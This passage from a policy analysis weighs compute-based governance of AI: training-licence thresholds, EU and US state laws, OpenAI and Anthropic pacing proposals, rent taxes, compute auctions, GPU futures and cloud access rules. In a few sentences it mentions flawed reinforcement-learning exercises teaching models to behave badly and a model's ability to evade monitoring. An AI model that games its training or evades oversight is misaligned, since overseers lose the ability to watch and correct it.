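At a third of its rated speed, a reasonable assumption for a large run, an H100 does about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second. For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations:

330 × 10¹² operations × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.85 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip-day

10²⁶ ÷ (2.85 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3.5 million chip-days

| Threshold (operations) | Chip-days | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Rent at $2.74 per chip-hour |
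|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 350,000 | 3,500 | $23 million |
| 10²⁶ | 3.5 million | 35,000 | $230 million |

Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine, would have to run continuously for about two months to reach the lower threshold. OpenAI could have reached the higher one in two days if it had used all the computing power it had at the end of 2025 for a single training run.

Licence checks by cloud companies would work well for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips. They would work less well for Google and Meta, which own many of theirs, so an agency would also need inspectors or a chip registry. Counting a customer's chips would not show whether the customer was training a model. But the remote-access rule of November 2026 already requires data-centre operators to check who owns their customers, and the operators could ask for a training licence at the same time.

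### What the law requires in late 2026

Several laws use compute thresholds, but the main ones in Europe and the United States require developers to report or document their work rather than get permission before training.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
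| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may hear about a run before it ends, but the developer does not need a licence to proceed. The Commission can act later and, in serious cases, order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

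California's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic supported the laws in both states and a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315. In June 2026 it went further and called for a federal agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models after mandatory outside testing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this to the inspections aircraft must pass.

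Congress has considered several bills without passing one. A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws but would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Agreement on an override is hard to reach. The Senate rejected one in 2025 by 99 votes to 1, when it came with no federal rules in exchange, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*.

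Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in September. According to Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, supporting the request with an independent evaluator's assessment. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this federal standard was too weak to justify overriding the states. Requiring a court order would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, but it would also slow their response to a dangerous model.

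These proposals mostly concern finished models. On 30 November 2026, Amodei came closer to proposing a training licence. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists his five principles for legislation. One would let regulators block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards were inadequate. Another would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor without human involvement.

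### Limits agreed between companies

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first, it would have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing.

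They suggested measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before further training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He gives the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent, and GPT-4 gave it 40 percent. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47 percent, began to produce major results in mathematics.

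Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He admits that companies test on different data, and that perplexity does not measure the gains from teaching a model to reason step by step.

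Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. The main problem is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

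| OpenAI model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also thinks a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on the first stage of training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed exercises can teach a model to behave badly. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

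Both companies would require better safeguards at higher levels of capability, but they disagree about who should enforce this. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI relies on agreement between companies and does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Competitors that agree to hold back their products also risk breaking antitrust law, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises AI companies on this problem. The antitrust risk would be lower for companies obeying a limit set by law.

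Outsiders also find it hard to verify voluntary restraint. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. Anthropic's stock-market filing had disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk, so the company probably did postpone the run. A licensing agency with access to cloud records could confirm this directly.

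### Can a compute threshold keep up?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and would fall below the European threshold a few weeks later. Regulators could lower the threshold, but that would bring in smaller developers and more harmless models.

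Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took far fewer. Anthropic's models were among the most capable in the world that year, so a licensing rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would have missed many of the training runs it was meant to cover.

Perplexity would capture these gains in efficiency, so a researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred it to a compute threshold. But perplexity misses reinforcement learning, which a count of operations can include. Before a run starts, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will use but can only forecast its loss. A licensing system could therefore use the number of operations to decide who must apply and test results to decide whether training may continue. The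 European Commission can already change its threshold and classify a model below it as a systemic risk. Anthropic's June framework would begin at 10²⁵ operations and later move to thresholds based on capability.

Training is also spreading across many smaller jobs. A developer might use 4 × 10²⁵ operations for the first stage, another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate training data. No single job would need a licence at a threshold of 10²⁶, though the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. California's law counts later training as well as the original run, and the EU Act's preamble also counts the generation of training data. A developer could still divide the jobs among several cloud companies, none of which would see the total. An agency could license the developer instead of each run, but it would then have to examine much more of the developer's work.

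These weaknesses matter less for a reporting duty than for a licence. If a threshold covers a harmless model by mistake, a reporting duty adds some paperwork, but a licence could delay the developer for months. A low threshold therefore makes sense for reports, and a much higher one, backed by tests, for licences.

### Incumbents and other countries

Licences may protect established firms, which can afford lawyers and safety teams and may gain too much influence over the agency that issues the licences. If an application costs $5 million, it adds about 2 percent to the cost of a $230 million run but 22 percent to the cost of a $23 million run. Anthropic's framework would reduce this problem by covering only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. However, the rules would not cover a small developer with a dangerous model,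 and a fast-growing developer would have a reason to stay just below the limits.

Large companies could also satisfy the rules on paper without becoming safer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. Outside evaluators working inside the company might help, but he says AI companies have not given them all the promised access.

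A national licence might also move training abroad. A government could apply it to its own companies wherever they train, as the United States does with the ownership rule in its export licences, but foreign companies could still train abroad without one. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposals an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, so an agreement between the two countries looks distant.

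ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If that is right, slower American progress would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back new releases for testing would shrink the lead less, and might even widen it.

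This conclusion depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American companies, which is hard to measure. It also becomes less reassuring the longer a limit lasts, because Chinese developers would eventually have nothing left to copy and would have to rely on their own research. A licence that delayed each run by a few weeks would therefore be much less risky than one that stopped large runs for years.

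## Could taxes, auctions or access rules do the job instead?

Priority orders, public computing programmes and licences all require officials to judge particular buyers or projects. A government can avoid much of that work by letting the market decide who gets chips and computing power. It can then tax the profits, set rules for auctions, or regulate how cloud companies treat their customers.

### Taxing profits instead of chips

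In the example of 100 units of computing capacity, a permanent tax of 50 on each unit eventually left 95 units in use instead of 120, because owners owed it even on a unit that barely covered its cost. A rent tax applies only to profit above a normal return, the least that investors need to make building worthwhile. When the price is 100, a unit that costs 20 a year to run and 40 a year to build (including a normal return) earns 40 of such profit, and a 50 percent rent tax takes 20 of it. Investors still build until there are 120 units and the price falls to 60, when nobody owes any rent tax. The rent tax raises 2,000 in the first year and less in every later year, while the tax on each unit raises 5,000 in the first year.

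The tax deters building if the government shares in the gains but not the losses. Suppose, as before, that a new unit will face a price of either 100 in a boom or 20 in a glut.

| | Investor's profit in a boom | Investor's profit in a glut | Chance of a boom needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 40 | −40 | 50% |
| 50 percent tax on gains, nothing back on losses | 20 | −40 | 67% |
| 50 percent tax on gains, 50 percent refund of losses | 20 | −20 | 50% |

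Memory makers lost money in 2023 and earned very large profits in 2026. A tax that began in 2026 and ignored the earlier losses would treat them in the way shown in the middle row.

Measuring a normal return is harder than in the example. Suppose a cloud company pays $30,000 for a chip that earns $12,000 in its first year after running costs, and the tax office allows a 10 percent return. If the company spreads the purchase over six years, it deducts $5,000 for depreciation and $3,000 for the return, leaving a taxable rent of $4,000. If it spreads the purchase over four years, the rent is only $1,500. Nobody can be sure which lifetime is right, partly because the price of computing time swings so widely. According to the consultancy BCG, an hour on an H100 cost around $8 at its peak in early 2024, $1.96 in late 2025 and $2.64 in April 2026.

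A cash-flow tax avoids this problem. At a 50 percent rate, the government would refund $15,000 when the company bought the chip, then take half of everything the chip earned after running costs. Officials would not have to estimate the chip's lifetime or a fair return. But five big cloud companies now invest more than $750 billion a year, so refunds could approach $375 billion a year. A government could instead let companies carry losses forward with interest, although a company that went bankrupt would never get its refund.

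Nvidia is a harder case than the cloud companies because it owns few factories. Its most valuable assets are chip designs and software that its engineers developed over many years. If the tax office allowed a return only on buildings and equipment, it would count the return on that research as rent. A cash-flow tax would let Nvidia deduct spending on new research but would still take part of the return on research it did before the tax began.

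Much of the rent also arises abroad. The United States can tax Nvidia, Micron and its own cloud companies, but TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung earn most of their chip profits in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments would decide whether to tax those profits and would keep the money. Most other countries could tax only what local data centres earn, and a multinational can reduce those earnings by charging its local subsidiary more for chips or software. An importing country could instead tax each chip at the border. But if it bought only a small share of world output, local buyers would bear nearly the whole tax, because sellers could get 100 elsewhere and would ship there unless local buyers paid the full 150.

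A rent tax also does nothing for a start-up that cannot get a contract, unless the government uses the revenue to help it. That may be why the law article *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* proposes a "monopoly tax" on AI platforms only as a fallback if neutrality rules and closer scrutiny of mergers fail.

### Bidding for time on a shared computer

In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a shared computer at Harvard. Users bid in an artificial currency called yen, and people with more important projects received more of it. The price of an hour rose and fell with demand. Users got their yen back after their booked hours ended, which avoided the swings in use that monthly budgets tend to cause.

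Few computer centres followed. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues explain in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that such schemes were more complicated than their benefits justified, since most early shared machines had a single owner and cooperative users. Researchers turned instead to software that kept machines busy, but someone still has to decide whose job goes first. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* points out that users who set their own priority will always ask for the highest. American contractors did the same with their A-1 ratings in 1941.

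Shneidman and colleagues found that with artificial money, heavy users run out, other people hoard, and prices rise whenever new users arrive with a fresh allowance. They suggested using real money, but admitted that researchers dislike losing computer time to someone richer. They also noted that research grants may already give richer researchers more computer time.

### When a buyer needs an unbroken block

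Ordinary auctions work badly when a buyer needs several things together. Suppose a cluster is available on Monday and Tuesday. A laboratory needs both days for an uninterrupted training run worth $100,000, and either day alone is worth nothing to the laboratory. A start-up can use each day separately, and values Monday at $40,000 and Tuesday at $70,000.

If the owner auctions one day at a time, the laboratory can win Monday for just over $40,000 without knowing how much the start-up will bid for Tuesday. On Tuesday the start-up bids up to $70,000. The laboratory cannot recover Monday's payment, so it is better off outbidding the start-up than stopping. It pays $110,000 in total for a run worth $100,000. A cautious laboratory might therefore not bid at all, even in weeks when the start-up valued each day at only $40,000 and the laboratory should have won.

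A combinatorial auction lets people bid on packages. The laboratory can offer $100,000 for both days or nothing, so it never pays for a single day it cannot use. The start-up bids separately for each day. The auctioneer picks the combination of bids with the highest total, so the start-up wins both days with bids totalling $110,000. In a week when the start-up's bids totalled $80,000, the laboratory would win and, under a common payment rule, pay $80,000.

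Even a single day, divided into hours, offers 300 possible packages of consecutive hours, and nearly 17 million if the hours need not be consecutive. Software can now solve many allocation problems of this kind, but bidders still have to specify what they want. The journalist Felix Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, describes a plan by the trading company OneChronos and Auctionomics, the firm of the auction designer Paul Milgrom, in which AI agents would turn a plain-English request into a detailed bid. A customer might, for example, prefer B200s but accept more hours on H100s at a lower price.

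A buyer must still forecast how much computing a job will need, often before anyone has run it. One that bids for too little cannot finish the work, and one that bids for too much is more likely to lose to a buyer with a smaller request.

### Exchanges and futures in 2026

Amazon started a bidding market for its unused servers in 2009 but later replaced it with prices that follow longer-term supply and demand. SF Compute, an independent marketplace, sells time on GPU clusters and lets buyers resell it. According to BCG, customers commit to about 92 percent of new data-centre capacity before it is built, so these markets reach only a small part of the industry.

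Financial companies have tried to create futures, contracts that fix a price today for a later date. In August the exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced futures on the rental prices of H100 and B200 chips, to start on 5 October if regulators approved. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and settles in cash. A company that expected to rent 1,000 H100s for a month in 2027 could buy 1,000 contracts at $2.70 an hour. If the rent rose to $4, the contracts would pay $949,000, enough to cover the increase. But they would not deliver any chips, so a start-up that no cloud company would serve still could not train its model.

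The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, asked for public comment before deciding how to treat GPU futures, so CME would not have approval by early October, according to Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, had complained in August about the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026). A rival exchange, ICE, had also announced GPU futures with the data company Ornn (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*, 2026). *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that by late October the regulator had more than 100 replies and the exchanges were still preparing to launch. Europe moved sooner, with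 Compute Desk (2026) announcing futures on four Nvidia chips on 3 December, open to professional traders on a venue that Cyprus regulates.

These contracts depend on a reliable price index, and the indexes disagree. Silicon Data put the rent for a B200 at about $5.86 an hour around the start of October, according to a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic. EconoTimes gave $9.52 for late November, after a month in which another measure of B200 rents had fallen. According to the column, traders tried to create a market in internet bandwidth in 1999 but struggled to agree on a standard because quality varied so much. The effort collapsed along with its backer, Enron.

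### What bidding cannot fix

The FCC could auction radio spectrum because the government controlled it. Private companies own nearly all AI chips and can decide how many to put up for sale. In the earlier example, a single owner of 100 units earned the most by renting out 70 at 160 each. An auction would not change that, because the owner could offer only 70 units and bidding would still raise the price to 160.

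These markets have less effect on Nvidia's position, because they price the rental of chips it has already sold. Nvidia could even benefit from a transparent rental market, which would let it see how much its customers earn from each chip.

Large sellers could also distort the index. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) asks how to stop a cloud provider from moving a settlement price by changing its posted rates or holding back capacity while the index is being calculated. A company with 100,000 contracts that gain when the price rises would make $7.3 million from an increase of 10 cents an hour.

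Futures could add some supply, because lenders charge less when a borrower's income is more certain. BCG, which advises companies in this market, estimates that a reliable futures market would save data-centre companies $116 billion in interest on $3.6 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, or only about 3 percent. Salmon also thinks transparent prices might increase demand faster than supply, which would raise sellers' margins.

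### Equal terms, separation and regulated prices

Utility law deals with sellers like these more directly. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues for applying the rules governments developed for railways, telephone networks and power companies to the lower layers of AI. *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, from the Open Markets Institute, an American campaign group, makes a similar case.

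Antitrust lawsuits are already available for such problems, but they begin only after the harm and can take years, by which time the chips may be obsolete. American plaintiffs also face sceptical courts. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled against internet providers that had accused AT&T of charging them a high wholesale price for access to its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The court reasoned that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them.

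An equal-terms rule would create that duty. Suppose a cloud company has 100 units, its own AI laboratory wants 60 and outside customers want 90. It could give its laboratory all 60 and leave 40 for everyone else. If it had to fill the same share of every request, the laboratory would get 40 and the outsiders 60. A regulator would have to check one ratio and would not have to judge any customer's project. But the laboratory could inflate its request to 120 units and get 57, so someone would also have to check its requests.

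Equal prices would achieve less than equal shares. When a cloud company charges its own laboratory, the money stays in the company, so it could charge everyone a very high price and lose nothing on its own use.

Separation removes this problem by stopping a cloud company from owning an AI developer. In the earlier foreclosure example, the company kept a chip worth 12 to a competitor because selling it would have cost its own AI service 5 in profit. Without an AI service to protect, the company would sell the chip. Google would have to give up Google DeepMind, and a rule that also covered investments would affect Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

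Narechania and Sitaraman are more cautious about separating chips from cloud services, because designing the two together may bring benefits. For those layers they suggest equal terms, compatibility between providers and a public cloud. Their caution looks wise, since Google developed its TPUs largely for its own use, and a strict separation rule might have prevented the strongest alternative to Nvidia. Narechania and Sitaraman also warn that companies may use technical arguments for integration, accurate or not, to defend their profits. They compare this to the old debate over whether cable companies should open their networks to rival internet providers, in which opponents argued that good service required control of the infrastructure.

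Price regulation is the most interventionist of these options, and it brings back rationing whenever the regulated price is below the market-clearing price. Regulating only cloud prices, based on cloud companies' costs, would preserve all of Nvidia's margin, because those costs include what the companies paid Nvidia. Nvidia could even charge more, because the cloud companies could pass on the increase.

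The main objection to all three rules is that owners invest less when they must share. The Supreme Court warned in *Trinko*, a 2004 telephone case, that forced sharing may discourage both the owner and its rivals from building. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that start-ups also invest less when a dominant platform can copy or exclude them, and that equal-treatment rules for internet carriers helped online services grow. Both effects are plausible, but in a shortage, lower investment by owners is more worrying because cloud companies pay for most new data centres. However, equal terms alone would still let them charge the market price.

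Competition authorities have moved more cautiously than this. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services, and recommended an investigation that could lead to binding rules for both. That November the European Commission opened inquiries into whether to treat the two companies' cloud services as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, although they fall short of the usual thresholds. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud providers to help customers switch, and bans switching fees from January 2027. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff warned in a non-binding report in January 2025 that cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic could affect other developers' access to computing power. Easier switching helps customers only if another provider has spare capacity, and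 few did in mid-2026.

### The seven tools compared

| Tool | Who receives the scarcity rent | Who chooses the users | Effect on new supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | The agency, if it pays less than the market-clearing price; otherwise the seller | The agency, for its own order | Usually none, unless a cheap missing part is holding up production |
| Public computing programme | Users who get free time; chip makers still collect their price | Officials, expert panels or a lottery | Small at today's scale |
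| Export licence | Buyers elsewhere, through lower prices; smugglers and sometimes the treasury take a share | Officials exclude some buyers and sellers choose among the rest | Little in a shortage, lower in the long run |
| Training licence | Chip owners, as before | Owners, though officials can refuse a training run | Little, unless refusals make large clusters less profitable |
| Rent tax | The treasury takes a share and owners keep the rest | Sellers | Little if the government shares losses and investors trust it; otherwise lower |
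| Auction or exchange | Owners of the capacity | The highest bidders | Slightly higher if borrowing becomes cheaper |
| Access rules | Owners under equal terms; customers under regulated prices | Sellers, within rules that a regulator enforces | Uncertain under equal terms or separation; lower if regulated prices do not cover bad years |
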